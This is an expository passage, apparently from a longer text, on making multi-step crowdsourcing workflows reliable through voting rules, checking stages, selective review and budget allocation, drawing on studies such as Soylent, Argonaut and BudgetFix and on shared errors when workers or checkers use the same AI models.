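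Sometimes the software running a workflow introduces the final error. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter had stopped the coordinating agent, and the surrounding software then issued an answer that none of the agents had written. Before blaming workers, a requester should check that the software passed on what they submitted.

A step's own errors are the easiest to recognize because they appear even when its input is correct. If a step's error rate on correct input is already close to its error rate on input from earlier crowd steps, as it was for step 2 of the mystery, improving those earlier steps won't help much.

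An inherited false statement tends to reappear in recognizable form, like the sentence about the carpet, so a requester can search for it in earlier outputs. A missing item can't be searched for, so the requester has to list the items that should be present and count how many remain after each step. If an item disappears and every later step performs well on correct input, the step that lost it is the one to fix.

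When errors compound, accuracy falls by more than the bad inputs alone can explain. In the sorting example, suppose that 10% of the typed descriptions were wrong. Workers sort 96% of accurate descriptions correctly. Even if they sorted every wrong description incorrectly, keeping that 96% rate on the rest would give 0.90 × 0.96, or about 86%, overall. The measured 80% is lower, so they must also have done worse on accurate descriptions, perhaps because the bad ones confused them about the task. A gap of that size could be due to chance with 100 purchases, but would be hard to explain by chance with 400.

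A result above 86% suggests that the workers cured some errors. If they had sorted 92% correctly, they would have repaired more than half of the wrong descriptions. But cures and compounding can cancel out in the total, so scoring the accurate and wrong descriptions separately is safer.

A requester can test how reliably a step removes errors by planting known mistakes among correct items, having different workers repeat the step, and counting how many mistakes and how many correct items are removed each time. In the mystery, the step that removed irrelevant facts also marked facts about the terrorists' aliases as irrelevant.

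## Repeating a step and combining the answers

If a step goes wrong too often even when its input is correct, the requester can pay several workers to do it separately and keep the most common answer. The combined answer can be more accurate than any single worker's if the workers are usually right and make their mistakes independently.

Suppose N workers read the amount on a receipt, where N is odd, and each is right with probability p. As a worst case, assume that everyone who misreads it gives the same wrong amount. The majority is then right with probability

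Σ C(N, i) p^i (1 − p)^(N − i), summed over every i from (N + 1)/2 to N

Here i is the number of workers who are right, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to pick i workers out of N. If three workers are each right 70% of the time, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority is right 78% of the time. Five workers raise that to 84%, nine to 90% and fifteen to 95%.

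The French mathematician Condorcet described this effect in 1785. *Epistemic Filtering and Collective Hallucination* (Karge, 2026) states his theorem for voters who choose independently between two options. If each voter is more likely right than wrong, the majority becomes more accurate with every added voter and approaches certainty. If each is more likely wrong, voting lowers accuracy. Five workers who are each right 40% of the time produce a correct majority only 32% of the time.

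Accuracy improves slowly as workers are added, though. In the 20-step expenses claim, each step had to be right 99.74% of the time for a 95% chance of a correct total. If each worker is right 70% of the time, reaching that by majority vote takes 45 workers per step, or 900 answers for the whole claim.

### Asking until one answer leads

Many of those 45 votes are wasted. If the first ten workers all agree, the other 35 will almost never change the result. A cheaper rule is to keep asking until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Meyerson and colleagues used this rule for the million-step puzzle. It comes from the sequential probability ratio test, a statistical method that reaches a given error rate with the fewest observations on average.

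To see how reliable the rule is, take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w + k) × (1 − p)^w. Now swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence ends with the wrong answer k ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w + k). The first sequence is (p/(1 − p))^k times as likely as the second, whatever w is. Since every successful sequence has such a mirror image, the same ratio holds for the rule as a whole, and the right answer wins with probability

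1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If the votes are independent and every worker has the same accuracy, the strength of the evidence depends only on how many votes the leading answer is ahead by. A count of 8 to 0 is then as strong as a count of 58 to 50.

Each vote adds one to the right answer's lead with probability p and subtracts one with probability 1 − p, so the lead grows by 2p − 1 per vote on average. The expected number of votes needed to reach a lead of k is therefore about k/(2p − 1).

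For the 20-step claim, workers who are right 70% of the time need a lead of eight votes, which takes about 20 votes per step. (A lead of seven gives a 94.8% chance of a correct claim, just below the target.) Workers who are right 90% of the time need a lead of only three, which takes about 3.7 votes per step. The whole claim therefore takes about 400 votes at 70% accuracy and 75 at 90%.

The rule is slightly awkward to use on a crowd market because platforms such as Mechanical Turk made requesters set the number of answers in advance (Tran-Thanh, Venanzi and colleagues, 2013, *Efficient Budget Allocation with Accuracy Guarantees for Crowdsourcing Classification Tasks*). A requester can work around this by first buying k answers to every question, then buying more only for the undecided ones. With workers who are right 90% of the time and a required lead of three, the first round would settle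 73% of the questions.

### Better answers save more than better voting

With workers who are right 70% of the time, switching from a fixed majority to the lead rule reduces the votes needed per step from 45 to 20. Using workers who are right 90% of the time reduces this to 3.7, and even a fixed majority vote among nine of them meets the target. A requester could pay these better workers five times as much per answer and still spend less, so it is worth trying to improve accuracy with clearer instructions or a sharper photograph of the receipt before adding votes.

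If the requester knows how accurate each worker is, the more accurate workers' votes should count for more. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (Berend and Kontorovich, 2018) studies the best rule for independent voters, which weights each vote by log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the voter's accuracy. A 90% worker then outweighs two 70% workers who disagree, but not three. The paper also shows that the group's error falls roughly exponentially with the sum of (p − ½) × log(p/(1 − p)) over its members. By this measure, a 90% worker contributes about 5.2 times as much as a 70% worker, which is close to the ratio of 20 votes to 3.7.

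Each worker's accuracy is hard to know. A worker who gets two out of two test questions right may be excellent or lucky. With so little evidence, a vote using the cautious weights that Berend and Kontorovich analyze can no longer benefit fully from a single outstanding worker.

Another way to raise the average accuracy is to let people abstain. In Karge's model, voters learn from feedback on earlier questions how reliable they are, and vote only if they are confident enough. Suppose half of a group is right 90% of the time and the other half is guessing between two options, for an average of 70%. If all the guessers abstain, the remaining votes are 90% accurate and a step needs 3.7 votes. Even if the requester pays the people who abstain, the step takes about 7.5 payments instead of 20. Karge tested the model only in simulations, and real workers might keep guessing unless "I don't know"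 paid as well as an answer.

### How the cost grows with the number of steps

Longer workflows need more votes at each step, because all n steps share the tolerated total error d. Under the lead rule a step's error is about ((1 − p)/p)^k, so the required lead is

k ≈ ln(n/d)/ln(p/(1 − p))

Every extra vote of lead divides the error by the same factor, which is why the lead has to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. The total number of votes grows as n log n. The table gives the average number of votes per step for a 95% chance that every step is right:

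| Each answer is right | 20 steps | 1,000 steps | 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75 | 125 | 210 |
| 70% | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| 80% | 8.3 | 13 | 22 |
| 90% | 3.7 | 6.3 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 3.1 | 4.1 |

A tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about seven votes per step when workers are 70% accurate and 1.3 when they are 90% accurate. So length alone doesn't make voting unaffordable, if the accuracy of individual answers stays the same as the workflow grows. Using workers who are barely better than chance costs much more. At 55% accuracy, even the 20-step claim needs about 300 votes per step.

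### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

This theory began with computer hardware. In *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*, a set of lectures published in 1956, von Neumann (1952) examined how to build a dependable machine from parts that sometimes fail at random. One of his methods runs three copies of a circuit and passes their outputs to a part that reports the majority.

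In his machine, the part that counts the votes can also fail, so the output can never be more reliable than that last part. He found that even in the most favorable arrangement, each part must fail less than one time in six, or errors accumulate until the output is no better than a coin toss. If the parts fail 8% of the time, the error settles at around 10%. A crowd workflow avoids this limit when a computer program counts the votes, since the program hardly ever miscounts, but not when a worker reads the answers and decides between them.

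Tripling also required an enormous number of parts, because each additional level needed three copies of everything below it. For a calculation 160 steps deep, von Neumann estimated about 2 × 10^76 parts, which he reckoned was more than the number of electrons in the universe. A requester would have the same problem if three workers sorted each purchase, each worker needed a separate set of three readings, and so on down the workflow. Settling each step by a vote and passing on one answer avoids this multiplication.

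Von Neumann's better method was to replace each wire with a bundle of wires carrying the same signal and restore agreement within the bundle after every operation. He estimated that if parts failed 0.5% of the time, a computer with 2,500 vacuum tubes would need about 14,000 wires per bundle to run for eight hours between errors. Adding 25% more wires to each bundle would make the computer 1,600 times as reliable. Such large bundles were impractical with the technology of the time, but their size hardly depended on how reliable the machine had to be, for the same reason that the number of votes per step grows only logarithmically.

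### When the logarithmic factor is avoidable

Some tasks can be done reliably without more votes per step as the number of steps grows. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) studied procedures in which every answer has a fixed chance of being wrong. Repeating each of d steps often enough always works, and for a fixed overall error it takes a total number of answers proportional to d log d. They proved that the extra log d factor is necessary for merging two sorted lists and for determining whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even, but not for finding the largest item or checking whether at least one answer is "yes".

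The difference depends on how many answers have to be right. One misread item is enough to turn an odd count into an even one. But if the question is whether any receipt is over $500, the requester can drop most receipts after a few "no" votes and spend more only on those that get a "yes". The chance of dropping a receipt that is over $500 doesn't depend on how many other receipts there are.

Feige and colleagues' method finds the largest item through a knockout tournament, comparing each pair once in the first round, three times in the second, five times in the third and so on. Most pairs meet in the early rounds, which use few comparisons per pair, so 1,024 items need 3,049 comparisons, about three times as many as a knockout that compares each pair once. The best item can still lose, but multiplying the comparisons in every round by the same factor makes that as unlikely as the requester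 wants. Someone choosing the best of many captions could save money in the same way, by paying for fewer comparisons per pair in the early rounds than in the final.

Errors matter more in an expenses claim, because every amount affects the total. For the related problem of counting "yes" answers, *Tight Bounds for Noisy Computation of High-Influence Functions, Connectivity, and Threshold* (Gu, Li and Xu, 2025) gives the exact number of answers needed for large jobs with a very small tolerated error. If "yes" and "no" are both common, the lead rule needs the same number, apart from terms that become negligible as the job grows, so no other way of asking could save much.

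There is still no general formula for which tasks need the logarithmic factor, but Gu, Li and Xu (2026), in *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, proved a minimum number of votes for every yes-or-no result computed from yes-or-no inputs. The minimum depends on I, the number of inputs that would each change the result if flipped alone, averaged over random input values. Each task needs a number of votes at least proportional to I log I, and some need many more.

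### What voting requires

All these results assume that a program can tell when two answers are the same. It can easily treat "$14.50" and "14.5" as equal, but longer answers rarely match exactly. A worker who has a 90% chance of getting each word right has only a 12% chance of transcribing a 20-word passage perfectly, so the program should count votes for each word separately. When an answer can take many acceptable forms, other workers have to judge it.

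The right answer must also be the most common one, but it doesn't need a majority if wrong answers are scattered. Scattered mistakes also reduce the number of votes needed. Suppose 70% of workers read a receipt correctly and the rest are evenly divided among three wrong amounts. Collecting votes until one answer leads by four keeps the error below 0.13% and takes fewer than ten votes on average. If all the mistakes agree, the same error limit takes an average of 20 votes.

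Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that the average answer to every question leans toward the truth, reasoning that workers don't give wrong answers on purpose. But honest people can share a misconception, as when several workers in a row read "do not touch anything" as an invitation to ask. If a badly printed 7 looks like a 1 to most people, adding readers makes the wrong amount more likely to win.

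A few such questions can make a workflow unreliable. Suppose workers are right 90% of the time on 98% of the questions, but only 40% of the time on the other 2%, where all the workers who are wrong give the same answer. Their average accuracy is 89%, which would look fine in a test. With a lead of three, the error rate is about 1.7%. Increasing the lead to eight nearly eliminates mistakes on the ordinary questions but raises the overall error rate to 1.9%, because voting then picks the wrong answer more often on the hard ones. With unlimited votes, the error rate settles at 2%, and a 20-step claim is right only 67% of the time. For the claim to be right 95% of the time, no more than about one question in 400 could be of this kind, however much the requester spends.

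A high vote count can help identify these questions. When an answer needs a lead of three votes to win, the hard questions in this example take about eight votes on average, and the ordinary ones fewer than four. But if nearly everyone makes the same mistake, the vote ends quickly, so the count doesn't reveal the error.

### Workers who use the same AI tools

Voting also improves accuracy less when workers rely on a common source. If five workers answer independently and are each right 90% of the time, their majority answer is right 99.1% of the time. If three of them instead paste in the answer of the same AI model, which is also right 90% of the time, those three votes always decide the majority, so it is right only 90% of the time. The requester then pays for five answers without improving on the accuracy of a single worker.

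Recent crowd work may well have this kind of dependence. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in July and August 2025. They suspected AI use by 83.7% of the 49 Mechanical Turk participants and 8% of the 50 on Prolific. All the participants had approval rates above 98%, so hiring only people with good records would not have avoided the problem.

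40.8% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses. They may have shared a network, but some could have been the same person using several accounts. In that case, Amazon's rule that each answer must come from a different worker would not have guaranteed independent votes.

Xu and Malkin relied largely on signs such as copying and pasting, and could not confirm that an answer came from a model. Their survey included written opinions about drones, so it doesn't measure how often AI users would make the same mistake on a receipt. But if 84% of workers did copy from one model, a vote among five workers would include at least three copied answers about 97% of the time.

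Other researchers have also noticed different workers giving similar answers. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from crowds. Forty-four of those 100 had seen answers they believed came from AI, and 14 of the 44 mentioned high similarity between workers' answers as a sign. The researchers were reporting impressions rather than measurements, and those who never looked for AI use would not have reported it.

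Preventing AI use is difficult. When Xu and Malkin disabled copy and paste on Mechanical Turk, suspected AI use fell but data quality got worse. On Prolific, they asked 50 people to avoid AI and none appeared to use it, but the original group had only four suspected users, so the difference could be due to chance.

Replacing the workers with AI models doesn't eliminate shared errors. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) had GPT-4o mini label the same items using differently worded instructions and combined the labels by majority vote. A consistency score rose from 0.71 with one wording to 0.95 with ten, but the paper warns that voting can also reinforce a consistent mistake. In the million-step puzzle, Meyerson and colleagues found that the first two votes were both wrong on more moves than independent errors would produce. Discarding overlong and badly formatted answers removed some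 of these shared errors, but one move still took 18 rounds to settle.

Combining models from different families seems to help more than adding more models. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), models labeled harmful social media posts about a US election. A majority vote of three models generally agreed better with crowd workers' majority labels than single models did, especially when the three came from different families. Five models did slightly worse than three. Because the comparison measures agreement with the workers' labels, it can't detect mistakes the models and workers shared.

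## Having other workers check the answers

Suppose each purchase in the expenses claim also needs a one-sentence explanation. Good explanations will differ in wording, so the requester can't check them by counting matching answers. Instead, the requester shows each explanation and its receipt to another worker and asks a yes-or-no question: is the explanation acceptable?

A requester could in principle replace an open-ended task with many closed questions, but this can cost more. *Optimizing Open-Ended Crowdsourcing* (2016) discusses the task of marking where an object is in a photograph. A requester could ask workers whether the object is in each part of the picture, but an accurate outline might take hundreds or thousands of these questions. It is cheaper to have one worker draw a box around the object and another check the box by answering a single question.

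### How much a check improves the answers

Suppose 70% of the explanations are right, and a checker accepts 90% of the right ones and 20% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 explanations, the checker accepts 63 of the 70 right ones and 6 of the 30 wrong ones, so 91% of the 69 accepted explanations are right. If the requester throws away each rejected explanation and asks someone new, it takes 1.45 attempts on average to get one accepted.

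If a second checker, whose mistakes are independent, must also accept the explanation, about 57 right ones and one wrong one remain, and accuracy rises to 98%. In general, if checkers accept a share a of right answers and a share b of wrong ones, the odds that an answer is right after c acceptances are

p/(1 − p) × (a/b)^c

where p is the producers' accuracy. Here each acceptance multiplies the odds by 4.5.

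| Checks an answer must pass | Accepted answers that are right | Attempts per accepted answer | Microtasks, including checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 1 | 1 |
| One | 91.3% | 1.45 | 2.9 |
| Two | 97.9% | 1.73 | 4.6 |
| Three | 99.5% | 1.95 | 6.4 |
| Four | 99.9% | 2.18 | 8.2 |

Four checks are enough for the 20-step claim, where each step must be right 99.74% of the time. This method takes about eight microtasks per step, compared with 20 when workers who are right 70% of the time vote on a closed question. The difference comes from assuming that people judge an answer better than they produce one. If checkers accepted 70% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, an acceptance would be no stronger evidence than a vote from one of those workers.

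Getting checkers to reject more wrong answers usually improves accuracy more than getting them to accept more right ones. Cutting the share of wrong answers they accept from 20% to 10% raises accuracy after one check from 91% to 95%. Accepting every right answer instead of 90% of them raises it only to 92%.

In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to language models. If one model keeps trying until another accepts its answer, accuracy should approach the share of accepted answers that are right. They tested this with 144 pairings of models, allowing up to ten attempts per problem, and found that the formula predicted the improvement well.

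The calculation overestimates accuracy when some questions are much harder than others. Suppose workers get half the questions right 95% of the time and the other half 45% of the time. The average is still 70%, but after one check only 89% of the final answers are right, because more wrong answers eventually get through on the hard questions. On a question that only one worker in ten gets right, two out of three accepted answers would be wrong. A requester should therefore limit the number of attempts and personally review any question that reaches the limit.

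### When checkers make the same mistakes

A second check adds much less if it tends to miss the same errors as the first. Suppose one wrong answer in ten looks right to almost everyone, so checkers accept it 90% of the time but accept the other wrong answers only 12% of the time. On average they still accept 20% of wrong answers, so a test of individual checkers would give the same figures as before. One check still gives 91% accuracy, but a second raises it to 95% instead of 98%, and further checks can't raise it above 96%.

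Lu and colleagues measured this kind of overlap in language models on problems ranging from Sudoku to science questions. The more a checking model's own solutions resembled those of the model it was checking, the more wrong answers it accepted. Checking helped most when the checker came from a different model family and least when a model checked its own work. Models that were better at solving problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or from models in the same family.

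One possible reason is that newer models already check their work while solving. Qwen3 models used phrases such as "let me check" in 96% of their solutions, compared with 1–2% for the older Llama3 and Qwen2.5 models. The errors that remain may be the ones the model's own checking can't detect. All the models in the study are weak by late-2026 standards, so the size of the effect may have changed.

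Checking helped most with mathematics, logic puzzles and Sudoku, where confirming a solution can be much easier than finding one. It helped less with factual questions, because a checker who doesn't know the fact is no better able to judge the answer than the person who got it wrong.

The worker who produces an answer and the worker who checks it may use the same AI tool. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) had Mechanical Turk workers summarize research abstracts, an open-ended task, and estimated that 33–46% of them used a language model. If 40% of producers and 40% of checkers used the same model, both workers would have used it in about one check in six, even if no one checked their own work.

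### How Find-Fix-Verify works

Find-Fix-Verify, the method behind *Soylent*, uses checks to control open-ended editing. Bernstein and colleagues divided the work into three stages, which go as follows when a writer asks for a shorter text:

1. **Find.** Up to ten workers read a paragraph, and each marks at least one phrase or sentence that could be shorter. The software keeps the passages, called patches, that at least 20% of the workers marked.
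2. **Fix.** Three to five other workers each rewrite a patch. They can see the whole paragraph but can edit only the text around the patch. They also vote on whether to cut it completely.
3. **Verify.** Three to five new workers see the different rewrites in random order, with the changes highlighted. They flag those with bad grammar or style and those that change the meaning, and a majority vote removes a rewrite. For proofreading, they vote for the best correction instead.

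Workers who wrote a rewrite may not vote on that paragraph. Several workers fix each patch because one result in three or four is likely to be poor. If 30% are poor and the workers' mistakes are independent, the chance that every rewrite is poor is about 3% with three rewrites and 0.2% with five.

Having separate workers find and fix problems costs more than letting one worker do both in the same microtask, but it keeps the harder problems from being ignored. A worker who wants to do as little as possible will pick the easiest problem if given the choice, and so will the next one. When other workers have already chosen the passages to fix, a lazy worker has to deal with whichever one comes up. The separation also lets the software group rewrites of the same passage as alternatives. If five people each edited a whole paragraph, it would be hard to tell which of their changes were alternatives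 to each other.

### Most of the loss was in finding errors

Bernstein and colleagues tested the proofreading version on five texts in which they had counted 49 errors. The finders marked passages containing 33 of them, and the later stages fixed 29 of those. Overall, the workflow fixed 59% of the errors.

In the Verify stage, voters usually chose a correction that worked, even though 28 of the 62 suggestions were ungrammatical. A suggestion picked at random would have been grammatical only about 55% of the time, whereas the workflow fixed 88% of the errors it had found. The four it found but didn't fix each shared a patch with another error, and the fixers had corrected only the more obvious one.

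Even perfect fixing and verification would have raised the share of errors corrected only from 59% to 67%, because the finders had missed 16 errors and workers in the later stages weren't looking for them. The finders may have overlooked even more, since the researchers counted an error as found if it was anywhere in a marked passage, even if the passage had been marked for another reason.

The 20% threshold helps explain the misses. If one worker in five notices an error, there is a 62% chance that at least two of ten finders will mark it, which is enough to meet the threshold. With six finders, the minimum the software accepted, the chance is 34%. Hiring twenty would not help by itself, because four of them would then have to mark the error, and the chance of that is 59%. If two marks out of twenty were enough, the chance would rise to 93%, but the requester would also pay people to fix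 more passages that had nothing wrong with them.

A different kind of checker can help more than extra finders. Microsoft Word's grammar checker found only 15 of the 49 errors, but seven of those were among the 16 that the workers had missed. Together, Word and the crowd flagged 82% of the errors. (The conclusion of the *Soylent* paper describes these errors as found and corrected, but the workers had not fixed all of them.)

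### Verification was weaker in the shortening test

The shortening test used five other texts, with 24 paragraphs in total. The workflow cut them to between 78% and 90% of their original length. Workers proposed 126 rewrites, and 37 of them were ungrammatical. The Verify stage removed 19 of those 37 but also 15 of the 89 grammatical ones, so the share of ungrammatical rewrites fell only from 29% to 20%.

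The voters accepted 83% of the grammatical rewrites and 49% of the ungrammatical ones. By the earlier formula, acceptance therefore multiplied the odds that a rewrite was grammatical by 1.7 instead of 4.5. At that rate, it would take six independent rounds of voting, with three to five people in each, to make 98% of the accepted rewrites grammatical.

Bernstein and colleagues concluded from the proofreading test that workers are much better at verifying than at writing. The shortening test gives that claim less support. Its voters had a 26% error rate when judging the grammar of the rewrites, not much better than the writers' 29%.

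Part of the difference may come from what the voters had to do. A proofreading vote succeeds if one good correction wins. In the shortening test, the software offered the writer many possible lengths, so the voters had to judge every rewrite. The instructions also told each voter to flag at least one rewrite for style and at least one for changing the meaning, which could have led them to reject good rewrites when none were bad. The researchers scored only grammar, though, so some of the 15 grammatical rewrites that voters removed may have deserved it for changing the meaning.

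Workers who vote on each patch separately also can't catch problems between patches. In a technical text, one worker cut a phrase in parentheses and another cut the main phrase it belonged with. Either edit might have been fine on its own.

*Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (2023) describes a version of Find-Fix-Verify in which the language model GPT-3.5 replaced the workers, using about 127 calls per run. Its rewrites of the *Soylent* texts were grammatical but could still contain abrupt transitions, because separate calls had edited different parts. Better editing of each patch didn't solve this. An ordinary program also checked that each phrase to be replaced appeared in the text and that the replacement was shorter. Such checks cost almost nothing to run and can catch errors the model misses, but they don't measure whether a paragraph reads well.

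### What a shortened paragraph cost

The 24 paragraphs cost about $34 in total, or $1.42 each. Bernstein and colleagues list 1,256 workers for the test, which would be about 52 contributions per paragraph.

These figures are inconsistent. Workers received eight cents for finding, five for fixing and four for verifying, so even at the lowest rate 1,256 contributions would have cost about $50. The cost figures look more reliable because they match the design. On average, a paragraph had two patches, and the requester spent 55 cents on finding, 48 on fixing and 38 on verifying. That pays for an average of about 6.9 finders, 9.6 fixers and 9.5 voters, or 26 contributions. To reach 52 contributions, a paragraph would have needed nearly five patches.

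With F finders, m patches, and x fixers and v voters for each patch, the number of contributions is

F + m(x + v)

The number of patches matters most because each one leads to six to ten more microtasks. The number of new microtasks that one output of a stage creates in the next is called *fan-out*. Each additional patch cost about 43 cents. A Find stage that marks many patches therefore costs more than the finders' pay, since every patch goes on to the other two stages. Proofreading shows the effect because its paragraphs were full of errors. They cost $2.87 each on average, or about 59 cents for every error the workflow fixed.

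Very little of the money paid for text the writer would use. In a paragraph with two patches, at most two of the 26 contributions appear in any one version of the result. The rest were choices of where to edit, alternative edits, or votes. The three stages also had to run one after another. The typical shortening took less than two minutes of work, but the median waits for workers to accept the tasks added up to 18.5 minutes.

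### Reviewing only some of the work

Twenty-six contributions are affordable when each costs a few cents, but not when a single task takes an hour. Locu, a company that turned restaurant menus and other price lists on websites into structured data, had this problem. Haas, Greenstein and colleagues (2013), in *Reducing Error in Context-Sensitive Crowdsourced Tasks*, explain that these lists were hard to split because distant parts could depend on each other. For example, a list of toppings at the top of a menu might affect the price of a pizza at the bottom. Voting was also impractical, since two people could structure the same menu differently and both be right.

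Locu had one worker complete each list and paid its more trusted workers to review some of the results. A reviewer could correct the list or send it back with comments, and other reviewers sometimes checked the reviewer's work. The best workers moved up to reviewing. The company could not afford to review everything, so it trained a statistical model on several hundred thousand reviewed tasks to predict which new tasks contained the most errors. Using the model caught 23% more errors with the same amount of reviewing.

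*Argonaut* (Haas, Ansel and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version of the system, which had by then processed more than 1.3 million tasks. It used an average of 1.56 workers per task, compared with at least three for a majority vote. Most reviews of randomly chosen tasks would have achieved little, because in 62% of tasks reviewers changed fewer than 2.5% of the lines. The model based its predictions on information such as how long a task had taken and how much the worker had changed.

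The gain over random selection was largest when money was tight:

| Reviews per 100 tasks | Extra errors caught compared with random selection |
|---|---|
| 20 | 118% |
| 40 | 54% |
| 60 | 35% |
| 80 | 21% |
| 100 | 16% |

Even when there were enough reviews to check every task once, it was better to skip some good tasks and review some bad ones twice. Second reviews mostly found problems in different tasks than first reviews did. Among 39,180 tasks reviewed twice, only about 25% of the fifth that changed most in the first review were also in the fifth that changed most in the second, compared with 20% expected by chance. The researchers don't know whether second reviewers were more skilled, looked for different errors or caught what a tired first reviewer had missed.

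These percentages count every line that a reviewer changed as an error caught, which overstates how many errors reviewers caught. To test whether the changes were improvements, two of the researchers took 71 tasks in which the reviewer had changed more than 5% of the output and compared the versions from before and after review, without knowing which was which. The reviewers, who were trusted workers, had improved 51 of the tasks, left 13 about the same and made seven, or about one in ten, worse.

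A worker's record predicted errors less well than the features of the task did, although the usual approach to microtasks concentrates on identifying good workers. Haas and colleagues suggest that the company's incentives had already driven away poor workers, and that some lists were much harder than others. More than half the workers had stayed for at least two and a half years, which a requester with a single batch of receipts could not expect. New workers needed one to two weeks to become proficient, and reviewers checked everything they did for their first four weeks.

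The model also needed reviews of randomly chosen tasks, because the tasks it flagged as suspicious weren't representative of the rest. For example, a company that could review 30% of its tasks might use the model to choose 25% and pick the other 5% at random.

Selective review is best suited to work where one result doesn't affect others. A wrong price on an unreviewed menu affects one restaurant, and the company can tolerate a few such mistakes among thousands of menus. In the expenses claim, each step can make at most one error in 400, so a requester could skip a check only if the original answer was already almost certain to be right.

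## Dividing a fixed budget between stages

Suppose a requester has $100 to correct 50 sentences, or $2 per sentence. Whether that is enough depends largely on how much work the first stage creates for later stages.

In *Soylent*, one group of voters judged all the rewrites of a passage together. If each rewrite needs its own checks, the cost grows faster, because every suspected mistake leads to several fixes and every fix to several checks. With F finders who mark m places, x fixes for each place and v checks for each fix, the number of microtasks is

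F + mx + mxv

Suppose ten finders mark five different places in a sentence that contains one mistake. Five fixes per place and five checks per fix bring the total to 160 microtasks. At six cents for finding, eight for fixing and four for checking, the sentence costs $7.60 before Amazon's fee, and $5.60 of that goes on four places where nothing was wrong. Filtering reduces the cost quickly:

| What the requester passes on | Finds | Fixes | Checks | Cost |
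|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five places, all fixes | 10 | 25 | 125 | $7.60 |
| Two places, all fixes | 10 | 10 | 50 | $3.40 |
| One place, all fixes | 10 | 5 | 25 | $2.00 |
| One place, two different fixes | 10 | 5 | 10 | $1.40 |

Dropping a false alarm after the Find stage saves $1.40, while dropping a bad fix saves only 20 cents. But filtering early is riskier because it may drop the real mistake.

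### How much error to allow each stage

The cheapest way to divide the tolerated error d between the stages depends on what each one charges for an improvement.

Suppose a stage's error after N answers is exp(−rN), where r is the rate at which the error falls as answers are added. This is roughly true of voting. Under the lead rule, r is about (2p − 1) × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 0.34 for workers who are right 70% of the time and 1.76 for those who are right 90% of the time.

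If a stage has error e, one more answer reduces it by about r × e and costs c, so each cent removes about re/c of error. In the cheapest plan, this amount must be the same at every stage, or the requester could move a cent to a stage where it would do more good. Each stage's allowance is therefore proportional to c/r, its price divided by its rate of improvement:

e = d × (c/r) / (the sum of c/r over all stages)

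The table applies the rule to three stages with a total allowance of 5%. The rates are invented, but they correspond to votes by workers who are right about 61%, 72% and 66% of the time.

| Stage | Price | Rate r | c/r | Allowance | Answers | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find | 6¢ | 0.1 | 60 | 3% | 35 | $2.10 |
| Fix | 8¢ | 0.4 | 20 | 1% | 12 | $0.96 |
| Verify | 4¢ | 0.2 | 20 | 1% | 23 | $0.92 |

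The Find stage gets both the loosest target and more than half of the $3.98 because reliability is expensive there. Dividing the error allowance equally between stages would cost $4.10, only 3% more, so a requester who doesn't know the rates exactly loses little. Dividing the money equally is a worse mistake. Reaching the same overall target would then cost about $5.40, because most of the spending on fixes and checks would go toward errors that were already rare.

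Cutting the total error tenfold adds about $2.30 to the cost, whatever the starting error, until the remaining errors are mistakes that workers have in common.

The price of an answer should also include the work it causes later. If one finder in ten raises a false alarm that costs 60 cents to fix and check, a find costs 12 cents on average. Under the rule, the Find allowance then rises to 3.75%, and the requester should hire 33 finders instead of 35. With this much fan-out, filtering false alarms matters more than adjusting the number of finders.

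### Filtering candidates before they multiply

*BudgetFix* (Tran-Thanh, Huynh and colleagues, 2014) combines filtering with this kind of allocation. Its algorithm takes a maximum budget per sentence and calculates how many find, fix and check tasks to buy.

It assumes that each sentence has exactly one mistake and that finders mark it more often than any other place. It also assumes that most fixers can tell whether a marked place needs correcting, and that most voters can tell a right correction from a wrong one. These assumptions are fairly mild for spelling mistakes but less safe for open-ended editing, as the voting in *Soylent*'s shortening test showed.

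After the Find stage, BudgetFix keeps the most frequently marked place and any other whose share of the marks is within ε of the highest share. It therefore keeps fewer places when the finders agree than when they don't. Suppose ε is 0.2 and ten finders give three places six, three and one marks. Only the first place goes forward, whereas *Soylent*'s 20% threshold would also have kept the second. If the marks are instead split four, three, two and one, the first three places go forward.

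The Fix stage is a knockout tournament. In each round, the algorithm buys the same number of fixes for every remaining place, and workers can answer that there is nothing to fix. It then drops the place where the smallest share of workers, including the original finders, saw a mistake. The fixers therefore also check the finders' work. Once one place remains, voters choose among its corrections in a similar tournament. If all the fixers gave the same correction, the algorithm skips the vote.

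For the Find stage, Tran-Thanh and colleagues prove that N finders keep the real mistake with probability at least

1 − 2exp(−Nε²/2)

With ε = 0.2, a 95% guarantee requires N to be at least ln(40)/0.02, or about 185 finders, which would cost $11.10 per sentence. With ten finders, the formula gives a probability of at least −64%, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't be below zero.

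The formula is this loose because it has to cover every pattern of marks, including a near tie between the real mistake and a false alarm. If 60% of finders mark the real mistake and the rest all mark the same wrong place, ten finders would keep the real mistake nearly 95% of the time.

The full guarantee adds similar terms for fixing and checking. The algorithm chooses the numbers of answers that minimize the sum, which gives the allocation rule above. The sum falls exponentially as the budget grows, but it can start well above 100%. With ten finders and ε = 0.1, a setting that did well in the team's experiment, the Find term alone is 190%. The algorithm also limits how many places can go forward, and the guarantee does not account for the chance that this limit excludes the real mistake. The evidence that BudgetFix works in practice therefore has to come from its test results.

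### How much BudgetFix saved

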